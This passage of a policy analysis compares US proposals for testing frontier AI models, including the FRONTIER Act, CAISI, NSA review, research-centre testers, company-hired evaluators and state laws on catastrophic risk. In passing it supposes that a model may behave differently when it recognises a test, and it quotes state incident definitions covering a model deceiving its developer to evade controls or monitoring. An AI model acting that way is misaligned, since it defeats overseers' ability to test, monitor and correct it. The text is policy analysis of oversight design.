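Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, took a different approach in their draft Great American AI Act, released for comment on 4 June. Developers would publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and private verification organisations overseen by the Commerce Department would audit them, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* adds that the draft would write CAISI into law and authorise $100 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2029.

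On 23 July the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes as legislative text for one part of the draft. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and referrals to two House committees. The bill keeps the draft's private verifiers but apparently drops CAISI's funding, since a *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan mentions neither CAISI nor the $100 million.

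The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times Anthropic's threshold. It would require a licensed verifier only for "very large" developers, meaning companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. The verifier would judge whether a developer's safety framework, management and safeguards were adequate, including for models the developer used only internally. It would report at least every six months, but developers could release new models without waiting for a report. A Commerce Department official could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a developer substantially changed how it deploys a model, which can include publishing the model's parameters.

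The power to stop a model would belong to the commerce secretary, who could issue an emergency order against any frontier developer whose model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the secretary. The order could restrict the model's development or internal use as well as its release, and would work as follows:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order, after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent. The order lasts at most 45 days.
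2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The government must share the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The secretary can then issue a final order with a written finding. It lasts 90 days and is renewable on a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, and then appeal.

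The bill's prospects are uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting it and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would reportedly add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

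### The designs side by side

The July text of the FRONTIER Act stands in the table for the licensed verifiers of the earlier draft.

| | Present voluntary process | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models above a secret cyber threshold | The most capable models; no threshold given | Models above 10²⁵ operations from developers with large AI revenue or spending | Foundation models covered under Commerce Department rules | Models above 10²⁶ operations; verifiers only for very large developers |
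| Who tests | Several federal agencies | CAISI | The developer and an independent evaluator | NSA | Licensed private verifiers, who assess the developer |
| Time allowed | Up to 30 days | A legal deadline; no length given | No deadline before release | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | No deadline before release; reports at least every six months |
| If time runs out | Developer may release | Developer may release | A missing evaluation is a violation | Developer may release | Release does not wait for a report |
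| Who can stop a release | Nobody, under the order | Nobody | An agency or a court, depending on the option | NSA, through its recommendations | Commerce secretary, by emergency order |
| Appeal | None published | None, as there is no veto | Fast-track court review | None reported | Hearing, then federal court |

Congress could combine some of these ideas by adopting the compulsory CAISI test OpenAI proposes and giving the commerce secretary the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act. CAISI would then supply evidence about each new model, and the secretary would need a written finding to stop one. Either measure would be weaker alone, since CAISI could only advise and the secretary might have no recent government test to rely on.

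### What aviation and drug regulators can measure

Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are valuable but can kill many people if their makers get them wrong. He proposes basing AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. The comparison is a good argument for having someone other than the manufacturer check a dangerous product, and for being able to withdraw approval later, but it is less convincing about what the checks can establish.

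AI testers can measure whether a model breaks into a particular simulated network, but they can't yet use the result to estimate the chance that somebody will use the model to cause a disaster. Aircraft and drug tests measure something close to the harm or benefit that matters, under conditions similar to real use. An engineer can bend a wing until it breaks and compare the load with the greatest one expected in flight. A drug company can give one group of patients a medicine and another a placebo, then compare how many recover or fall ill.

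Applying test results to future attacks is a bigger obstacle than running enough trials. If a model failed 3,000 independent attempts in a row, testers could be 95% confident that its success rate on that task was below about 0.1%. At $168 each, the cost of a typical successful GPT-6.2 Astra run, 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000, which a government could afford. But the result would apply only to that network and that way of running the model. Patients in a good drug trial resemble the people who will take the drug, but nobody knows how to draw a representative sample of future attacks. Attackers also choose their methods after seeing the defences, and a model, unlike an aircraft wing, may behave differently if it recognises a test.

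Another advantage of drug trials is that the drug stays the same. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. AI models went from failing all of UK AISI's expert-level cyber tasks to usually completing them in about a year, so a trial even a tenth as long as the drug process could finish after the model was obsolete. In the same essay, Amodei complains that drug approval is too slow for the medicines he expects AI to produce.

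The FRONTIER Act's standard for verifiers is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $5 billion in benefits but might contribute to a disaster costing $100 billion. If the chance of disaster were 1%, the expected loss would be $1 billion and the model would pass. At 10%, the expected loss would be $10 billion and it would fail. No current test can reliably tell those two probabilities apart, so the verifier's conclusion would depend heavily on judgment.

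Khan points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or progress towards recursive self-improvement, although OpenAI's blueprint relies on CAISI to track both. A duty to monitor these risks has little force until experts agree on what to measure.

Regulators could still set requirements that testers are able to check. They could require, for instance, that a skilled team fail to find a universal jailbreak in 40 hours of work, or that the developer's monitoring detect a simulated attack within an hour. Such requirements would be closer to a crash test than to a full approval. Passing would show that a model met a specified standard of protection, but not how dangerous it was overall.

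### When the testers run out of time

A compulsory test also needs enough people to carry it out. Suppose the government has four teams and each takes six weeks to test a model. In a year, they can complete:

4 × 52 ÷ 6 ≈ 35 evaluations

If developers submit 45 covered models, about ten will be left over. That number of submissions is plausible, since five developers would reach it with nine releases each if every new size and major update counted.

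If the law lets developers release a model when the time for testing runs out, those ten are released untested. If the law makes them wait, the queue grows by about ten models a year. After two years, about 21 models would be waiting, and a new submission would wait roughly seven months for testing to begin. The testers' speed and skill are the same in both cases, but the shortage exposes the public to the risks of untested models in the first case and delays developers and their customers in the second.

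Reviews can miss the deadline even when there are enough teams to test all of a year's models. A six-week test takes 42 days, so under the American AI Security Act the NSA would need its 30-day extension every time. If a model waited more than 18 days for a free team, the review would exceed the 60-day limit. This could easily happen if several companies released models in the same month, even if few models were released during the rest of the year.

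Khan considers this the central weakness of OpenAI's blueprint, because the test constrains developers only as far as CAISI can carry it out, which is least when CAISI is busiest. She notes that the $100 million a year in the Great American AI Act draft would cover computing more easily than staff, since running tests is fairly cheap and the experts can earn much more in industry. She suggests funding CAISI to match its workload, or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension.

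The government could also reduce the workload by not retesting models after trivial updates. OpenAI proposes clear thresholds for when a new version of a model needs another evaluation. If 15 of the 45 submissions were trivial updates, four teams could test the remaining 30. But the government couldn't rely on version numbers to decide which updates are trivial, since the GPT-6.2 models were easier to jailbreak than their predecessors. A short check of the safeguards could identify which updates need a full test.

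There is a good argument for letting developers release a model if officials don't finish testing it on time. Otherwise, a government could block models by refusing to hire testers, without having to justify a ban. But requiring developers to wait would give AI companies much more reason to lobby for a well-staffed testing agency, because understaffing would delay their releases.

The law could set different defaults for different kinds of release when a test is not finished by its deadline. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers could start serving it to a limited group, with close monitoring, and withdraw it if the test later found a serious problem. A developer that wanted to publish the parameters would have to wait for the result. This would require more of open-weight developers because they cannot withdraw parameters once published, not because their models are assumed to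 be worse.

### Delay

The most obvious objection to compulsory testing is that it keeps useful models from people who need them, including defenders. Under the American AI Security Act, even a review that finished on time could use up half of a four-month lead over open-weight rivals. Gottheimer denies wanting to stifle innovation, and New Jersey 101.5 quotes him as wanting to "win the race the right way".

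A better reply is that testing can begin before the developer has finished the model. UK AISI worked on OpenAI's biological safeguards in the months before GPT-5 came out. If CAISI began with early checkpoints and needed only a short final check of the finished model, a six-week evaluation might delay release by a week or two. The final check would still be essential, since later training can change the model's abilities. Developers would also have to be willing, or obliged, to share unfinished models.

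If a delay applies only to public release, the company's own engineers might spend two extra months using a model that the government considered too dangerous for anyone else. The FRONTIER Act at least addresses this problem by including internal use in its assessments and emergency orders.

### Protection for large companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed rules that they could afford to follow, which gives smaller competitors reason to be suspicious. Khan warns that evaluations and audits could act as a tollbooth for start-ups trying to become frontier developers. The burden on start-ups depends largely on who pays. If the developer paid, a $5 million evaluation would add 0.05% to a $10 billion development budget and 5% to a $100 million one.

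The usual reply is to exempt smaller developers. A statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte supports the FRONTIER Act on the grounds that tying coverage to substantial spending leaves smaller innovators free to build without red tape. But an exemption based on a company's size can miss a dangerous model. A developer that had spent $9 billion in three years would not need a licensed verifier, however capable its model was.

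This gap is likely to grow as training becomes cheaper. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may eventually need less computing power and suggests adding a threshold based on capabilities. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so only Congress could extend it to a cheaper model that turned out to be dangerous. It would be fairer and safer to give the models of every developer near the frontier a short, publicly funded screening test, and require the expensive evaluation only for those that scored high enough to cause concern.

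### Political favouritism

A government that can stop a release can use that power to reward friends and punish enemies. Anthropic, whose models the government shut down in June, wants the agency to treat equally capable models alike and consider only what relates to a developer's evaluation record or the risks that the law covers. OpenAI's blueprint avoids the problem by giving nobody a veto. Khan considers avoiding a single government censor between a company and its customers a legitimate aim, but she adds that this removes the only firm way to stop a dangerous release.

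Politics can still influence releases when the law gives the government no veto. In June, a government request was enough to delay GPT-5.6. Officials who rely on informal influence don't have to give reasons, set an end date or face an appeal. A limited legal power that came with these obligations could protect developers better than no formal power, provided officials couldn't bypass it.

The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent that by making its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause would help, but an administration that gave another reason, such as the export-law grounds used against Anthropic, could argue that the clause did not apply.

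The time limits are also less protective than they appear. A provisional order could last 45 days, and courts could hear only constitutional challenges to it until the secretary issued a final order. Anthropic's suspension lasted 18 days. Under the bill, Anthropic could have demanded a hearing and seen the evidence, which would have been a real improvement, but a similar suspension could still begin and end without a judge reviewing it. The definition of the danger is also open to argument, because an "imminent" risk includes any "present" catastrophic risk. A secretary might therefore claim that a model qualified even if no attack was expected.

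### Acting on weak measurements

Testers can't reliably estimate the risk of a catastrophe, so critics can reasonably ask why test findings should take away a company's right to release a product. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act reply that the law doesn't need to settle the science. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far and praises it for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, an organisation that advocates independent verification, likes that competing verifiers could improve their methods and could lose their licences if their work proved inadequate.

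Flexible methods are better than a test that Congress fixed in 2026, but competition among verifiers can't show which one is right about an event that has never happened. A verifier might approve dangerous models for years before a disaster revealed the mistake, and if it wrongly rejected a safe model, the error might never be discovered. Revoking a verifier's licence is a useful penalty for poor work that can be detected, but poor work on catastrophic risks will often be hard to detect.

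## Who should run the tests, and who should see the results?

Four kinds of tester are under discussion in the United States: licensed private verifiers (the option in the FRONTIER Act), a civilian standards body such as CAISI, an intelligence agency such as the NSA, and a federally funded research and development centre. The last is a non-profit laboratory that works mainly for the government agency that sponsors it. The four differ in what they know and in who can put pressure on them.

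### CAISI's year

Scientists in a civilian body can publish their work, discuss it with universities and companies, and test for biological and chemical dangers as well as cyber attacks. CAISI has few staff, but Transformer reports that many people consider them among the strongest technical experts in Washington. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's research on making models behave as intended, heads its work on AI safety. CAISI can get some of the classified information it lacks from the agencies in its TRAINS Taskforce.

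CAISI answers to the head of NIST, and through NIST to the commerce secretary and the president. No law sets out its duties, so an administration can replace its director, change its instructions or keep its findings private without asking Congress. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, CAISI's new director, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer links his removal partly to the administration's dislike of the company. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and did not explain why.

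In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Officials suspended Anthropic's models and delayed GPT-5.6 the same month, so outsiders had no CAISI findings to judge either decision by. In August Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as CAISI's acting director.

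Two former government officials told the Associated Press that officials had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 8 November 2026). They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House didn't answer specific questions about CAISI. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or tone down its findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money.

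The hopeful view has some merit. CAISI's evaluations had little influence in June, when people close to the president made the decisions. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute still publishes results, including an account of its own accident in July. A tester can therefore work near the top of government without being silenced. But an informal reporting line makes interference hard to detect, because outsiders can't tell who asked for a change to a finding or why.

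### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group that will coordinate the government's work on AI. It reports to him and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. His three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Department of War and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. None of the four works for the Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of.

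The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI, which would end on 12 February 2027 (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The Force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The last subject at least brings loss of control into the government's review.

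Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, adds that the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. If companies report promptly, this could give officials information that scheduled tests would not.

Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that Clayton's and Michael's appointments frame model safety as a national-security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy. He thinks this overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. But according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the Force's final report is also supposed to cover civil liberties, so its remit is broader than its leadership suggests. Representative Lori Trahan's objection that the Force lacks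 a durable strategy authorised by Congress is harder to answer, because a president created the Force by announcement and can end it the same way.

### Money, staff and a law for CAISI

CAISI has far less money than UK AISI, though published comparisons differ. The Associated Press gives CAISI's allocation as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, which would make CAISI's budget about one-sixth of the British one. The difference comes mostly from a loan. Transformer counts about $15 million for CAISI this year, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years. The two comparisons imply similar British budgets:

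8 × $10 million = $80 million

6 × $15 million = $90 million

Transformer's ratio is slightly under six, so its British figure is slightly under $90 million. Congress gives CAISI about one-eighth of the British figure each year, and CAISI can spend about one-sixth of it while the loan lasts. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. It had the resources to spend five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network that two models then solved on the first try. An office of CAISI's size would struggle to replace its tests as quickly as models solve them.

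On 25 June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

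Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, said $20 million was not enough. He offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million but withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew exactly how much CAISI needed. According to Transformer, House rules barred the committee from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. The cap matters because more money is of limited use to a testing agency if it can't hire people who know how to attack a model.

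The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and either join another office in the Commerce Department or become a separate agency within it. Some members of Congress have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State because they worry that the Commerce Department's main purpose, economic growth, could conflict with safety testing. The Department of Energy is a plausible home because it has national-security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, but a new secretary could silence CAISI there as easily as at Commerce.

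A statute would make it harder for a president to abolish CAISI or let its work lapse. It would have made less difference to the events of April and June unless it gave the director a fixed term and required CAISI to publish. Neither Roll Call nor Transformer reports such provisions in the bill. Like the bills on release, the bill will expire in early January unless both houses pass it by then.

### The NSA as author and examiner

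The NSA's staff know how states break into computer networks, including through software flaws that nobody has made public, so they can judge better than CAISI whether a model's skills would matter against a well-defended target. They have no comparable advantage in biology. The agency answers to the defence secretary and the president, and congressional committees oversee much of its work in closed sessions.

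The NSA publishes little, so nobody would need to silence it. Its conflict of interest is a greater worry. The agency protects American networks but also breaks into foreign ones, so it has reason to warn others about a model that is very good at finding flaws, yet might also want to use it. The agency may handle this conflict well, but outsiders have no way to find out.

In an October memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu objects to the NSA director both setting and applying the threshold for covered frontier models. IAPS also reads Executive Order 14409 as giving the director both jobs. The director must consult other officials, but none of them has to repeat the test.

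Liu worries that the NSA might designate a model that isn't especially dangerous, which would delay its developer and waste the government's time. She also worries that it might fail to designate a dangerous model, which could then reach the public without the safeguards it needed. She thinks developers have less reason to take part in a voluntary process if they can't examine the test or check that officials apply it the same way to their rivals.

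### A research centre between developer and agency

Liu proposes that federally funded research centres do the testing. Her candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and a centre run by the non-profit MITRE, all of which already do classified work. The process would go as follows:

1. The agencies named in the order write the classified benchmarks.
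2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Defense Department assigns it to a research centre.
3. The centre tests the model on isolated computers and keeps complete logs.
4. It sends the government a classified report that places the model above the threshold, below it or in an "undetermined" category, and explains its methods and the model's limitations.
5. The NSA director decides whether to designate the model.

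The "undetermined" category is a good idea, because a model's failure to complete an attack often has more to do with the testers' limited budget than with the model's abilities. The federal government already separates testing from deciding when it buys cloud computing services. Under a programme called FedRAMP, outside assessors test a service's security and report their findings, and officials then decide whether the risk is acceptable.

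Liu gives rough costs in the memo's full text, part of the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). She expects 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first, which would need 38 to 58 full-time technical staff. That is less than 1% of the 6,053 staff-years that Congress lets the Defense Department buy from such centres annually. She suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year afterwards. Liu acknowledges that these figures are starting points and that the department would need to make a formal estimate.

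Liu argues against giving this money to CAISI because it is too small to complete enough evaluations within the order's 30 days, and because it isn't one of the national-security agencies to which the order gives authority. The first reason is circular, since the annual budget she proposes is two to five times what Congress gives CAISI now. The second is better, although CAISI's agreements already allow testing in classified environments. The best reason to use the research centres is that they already have secure buildings and staff with clearances, so they could probably start sooner.

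Developers would have little influence over these centres, because their contracts restrict outside work and their money comes from the government. Their sponsor, the Defense Department, would have much more. It would pay for the tests and it includes the NSA, so a centre that kept contradicting the NSA might worry about its next assignment. Liu mentions concerns from Congress's audit office about weak oversight, contracts awarded without competition and centres that expand beyond their missions. She is right that such problems don't make the centres' engineers less capable, but they do raise doubts about how well sponsors oversee the centres.

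A different sponsor would reduce this problem. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, another proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, would create such a centre for the Commerce Department. But even Liu's version would improve on the current arrangement, because if the NSA director overruled a centre, its report would still exist, and an inspector general or a member of a congressional intelligence committee could ask why the director had overruled it.

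### Evaluators that companies hire

Private evaluators can pay competitive salaries, change their methods quickly and work inside a company longer than a government review lasts. But they usually don't have access to classified information. They answer to their clients and, under a law like the FRONTIER Act, to the officials who license them.

The weakness of outside evaluators is that the developer chooses and pays them. The Associated Press points out that developers can limit these evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. A firm with about five possible clients would take a serious financial risk by upsetting one of them. Khan suggests that, with so few frontier developers, having the government run the assessments could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing. She says the government would first need, among other things, model access, the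 newest methods and people with the developers' expertise. Agencies would also need workable arrangements for security clearances and data sharing, which she warns could be harder than gathering the intelligence.

In September 2026, Amodei called for independent evaluators embedded within AI companies, and Anthropic committed to this unilaterally. Altman pledged that month that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said that an outsider who sees only the finished model can't verify what happened during internal use. Embedded evaluators could address this problem. Their value will depend on what they can see, whether they can publish without the company's approval, and what happens if the company wants them to leave.

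On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord, which also gives outsiders a role. Each company is to have an independent external "auditor or evaluator" assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter. These controls should monitor what models can do during training and deployment, and stop them from breaking into other systems. The accord says it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law.

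Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the six companies agreed on 3 December to hire their auditors by 31 December. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and their board committees will aim to meet by the same date. The auditors could therefore start a month before the standards are ready. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the signatories will meet regularly to establish standards, so the companies will both write the rules and choose who checks them. The dates make it possible to see whether a company has done what it promised on time, but not whether an audit was any good.

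Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on civil rights and technology, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies both set up internal evaluations and hire outsiders. One answer is that the accord's auditors check a company's controls and don't have to measure what its model can do.

Government testers can also use classified knowledge, and they can give the same test to every developer's model, whereas an evaluator hired by one company may never see a rival's model. They can test models whose developers have hired no evaluator, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's. They could also check private evaluators' work by retesting a few of the same models and comparing the results. This would be a sensible use of a small budget, because the evaluators wouldn't know which models the government would retest and so would have reason to be careful with all of them.

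Government testing is still no substitute for embedded evaluators, who could watch a model for months before officials got access to it. But Toh is right that letting companies police themselves, without settling what the government's testers are for, weakens independent checks.

### Secrecy and publication

The best argument for secrecy is that a test report can help attackers. If testers reported that a technique defeats a model's safeguards, criminals could use it until the developer fixed the problem. The test questions can be as revealing as the results. Suppose intelligence officers know that a hostile group can't get past one step in making a virus, and they ask testers to check whether models can help with it. Publishing that test would show the group, and others like it, which step the government considers decisive.

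Secrecy also encourages developers to cooperate. They show government testers material that would interest their competitors, such as unreleased prototypes and internal policy guidance, and in a voluntary system a developer that feared leaks could stop sharing it. The order therefore makes early access subject to "confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements" (quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the same protections in its account of the August framework.

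This argument supports keeping companies' secrets, but it doesn't show that developers would withdraw if testers published their findings. UK AISI publishes detailed results on named models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies still give it access. It can publish them partly because it leaves out the details an attacker would need.

Publishing test results helps people find mistakes. UK AISI disclosed the configuration error in its Zero Energy test when it published the results, so readers could discount them. If it had only told a minister that two models had passed its hardest test, nobody outside government could have done so. Publication also lets a developer check whether officials treated its rivals the same way, which Anthropic couldn't do in June. And it gives the public some reason to trust a decision besides confidence in the people who made it.

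Tech Policy Press contrasts the order with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where agencies publish their criteria, take public comment and keep records that courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually review. The comparison is fair for criteria and procedures but less so for detailed results, because details of how an AI model fails a security test could help an attacker in a way that crash-test results don't.

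Officials could write a public summary with a classified annex. For example, the summary might report that four experts spent 40 hours attacking a model's biological safeguards, found two universal jailbreaks and confirmed that the developer had fixed both. The annex would contain the jailbreaks and the questions the model had answered. Outsiders would struggle to detect a misleading summary, so someone with a security clearance who had no part in the test should compare the summary with the annex.

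Another option is to publish the criteria for review and keep the tests secret. A separate Tech Policy Press article suggests a public threshold based on computing power or capability, which officials would update as models improved. Developers would know whether to expect a review, but they wouldn't see the classified tests, so they couldn't train a model to pass them. A threshold based on computing power would be easy to apply, but it would miss a small model that somebody had made unusually dangerous.

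Officials can also wait to publish their findings until the developer has fixed the flaws, as security researchers commonly do with software. CAISI privately reported two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI fixed them within a business day, and the public learned about them later. Waiting works for a model on a company's servers, but the developer of an open-weight model can't repair the copies other people already have.

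Companies' own reports need a similar compromise. OpenAI's blueprint would let developers remove material from their public safety reports to protect security or trade secrets, and Khan warns that these categories are broad enough to cover almost anything. She proposes that developers file the complete report confidentially with a regulator, and that an adjudicator settle disputes over what the developers removed.

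### Choosing the trusted partners

Publication matters most for the part of the order that gives trusted partners early access to covered frontier models, although this part involves no test results. Early access can help a hospital or power company repair its systems before attackers have the same tools, but it can also give a company an advantage over its competitors. The government has published no criteria for choosing these partners, and Liu warns that it could favour companies with good connections over those with the greatest need.

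She cites as an earlier example the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, created in 2021 to work with industry on protecting networks. CISA never published clear rules for membership, and the collaborative's first members were mostly large technology and security companies, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks. CISA's advisory committee later told it to make the requirements and process for joining more transparent.

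Liu wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the public, the NSA and CISA. A partner would have to show how it would use early access to protect critical infrastructure, keep the model secure and log its use. Its commercial advantage would have to be in proportion to the public benefit. A commercial relationship with the developer could not be the basis for choosing a partner, and officials would review each partner periodically. She estimates a one-time cost of $2.5 million and less than $1 million a year for upkeep.

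Most of these criteria are easy to check, but it is hard to weigh commercial advantage against public benefit. A bank that used a model to repair its own software would both protect its customers and save money, and officials would have no obvious way to compare the two. It might be simpler to reserve some places for organisations that could not otherwise afford these tools, such as the rural hospitals and local utilities mentioned in the order.

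The rule about commercial relationships would probably change current practice, because officials appear to have approved partners from developers' lists of existing customers. Liu also recommended publishing the criteria before the government chose its first partners, but officials had already been approving partners for more than three months when her memo appeared on 9 October.

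## What other rules apply to AI developers, and which harms do they cover?

Much of the law that binds AI developers applies whether or not a government has tested their models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the same catastrophic risks that CAISI and the NSA test for, but these laws regulate what companies do and disclose. Older laws on discrimination, fraud and privacy cover harms outside the scope of national-security tests. Congress has been considering whether to override some of the state laws, possibly before federal oversight is ready to replace them.

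### Three state laws on catastrophic risk

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, an ambitious bill on frontier models, and asked a group of experts to propose an alternative. Their report led to SB 53, which a California State Assembly analysis describes as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026. New York passed its RAISE Act at the end of 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final, amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 in early July. According to the Daily Herald, he said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to do so.

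The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the bill's duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. New York and Illinois use the same definitions.

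The cyber clause is narrower than the threat the government tests for. It would apparently not cover an attack on a power grid that a criminal carried out by closely directing a model, because a human would be supervising the model.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; some duties start in 2028 |
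| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York's final law is milder than the original version, which allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Even for the smallest company the law counts as large, a $1 million fine is only 0.2% of annual revenue. Most developers would probably worry more about the publicity from a state lawsuit.

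### Published frameworks

No public rule determines what happens after a federal test of a model goes badly. SB 53 requires each large developer to write and publish its own rules, called a frontier AI framework, so outsiders can see how the company has committed to respond to test results. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model's abilities could be catastrophic, which safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews that decision and those safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company.

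The commitment has legal force because a large developer that breaks its own framework faces the same penalty as one that never published one. The developer also may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. California therefore still requires some disclosure about new models, even though the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June.

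The weakness is that the company chooses its own promises. The state's attorney general can check whether a company kept a specific promise, such as holding back any model for which a skilled team finds a universal jailbreak within ten hours, but a promise of "appropriate mitigations" is almost impossible to break. Because the law punishes broken promises, cautious lawyers have a reason to write vague ones. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The amended RAISE Act, as printed by the New York State Senate (2026), is slightly stricter because it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject.

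All three laws also cover risks that arise before a model's release, when outsiders have often seen little of it. In California, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A summary written by the company provides much less than the access METR wants for judging such risks, but officials can at least ask about it.

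In the framework, the developer must also explain how it protects the parameters of unreleased models from theft. None of the laws sets a minimum standard of protection. A company with poor security could comply by describing it accurately, and a test of the model's abilities would not detect poor security.

### Incident reports

A test is an attempt to find out what a model could do, and incident reports collect what models have actually done, including long after release. The three state laws count four kinds of critical safety incident:

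- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's parameters without authority, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer or user loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

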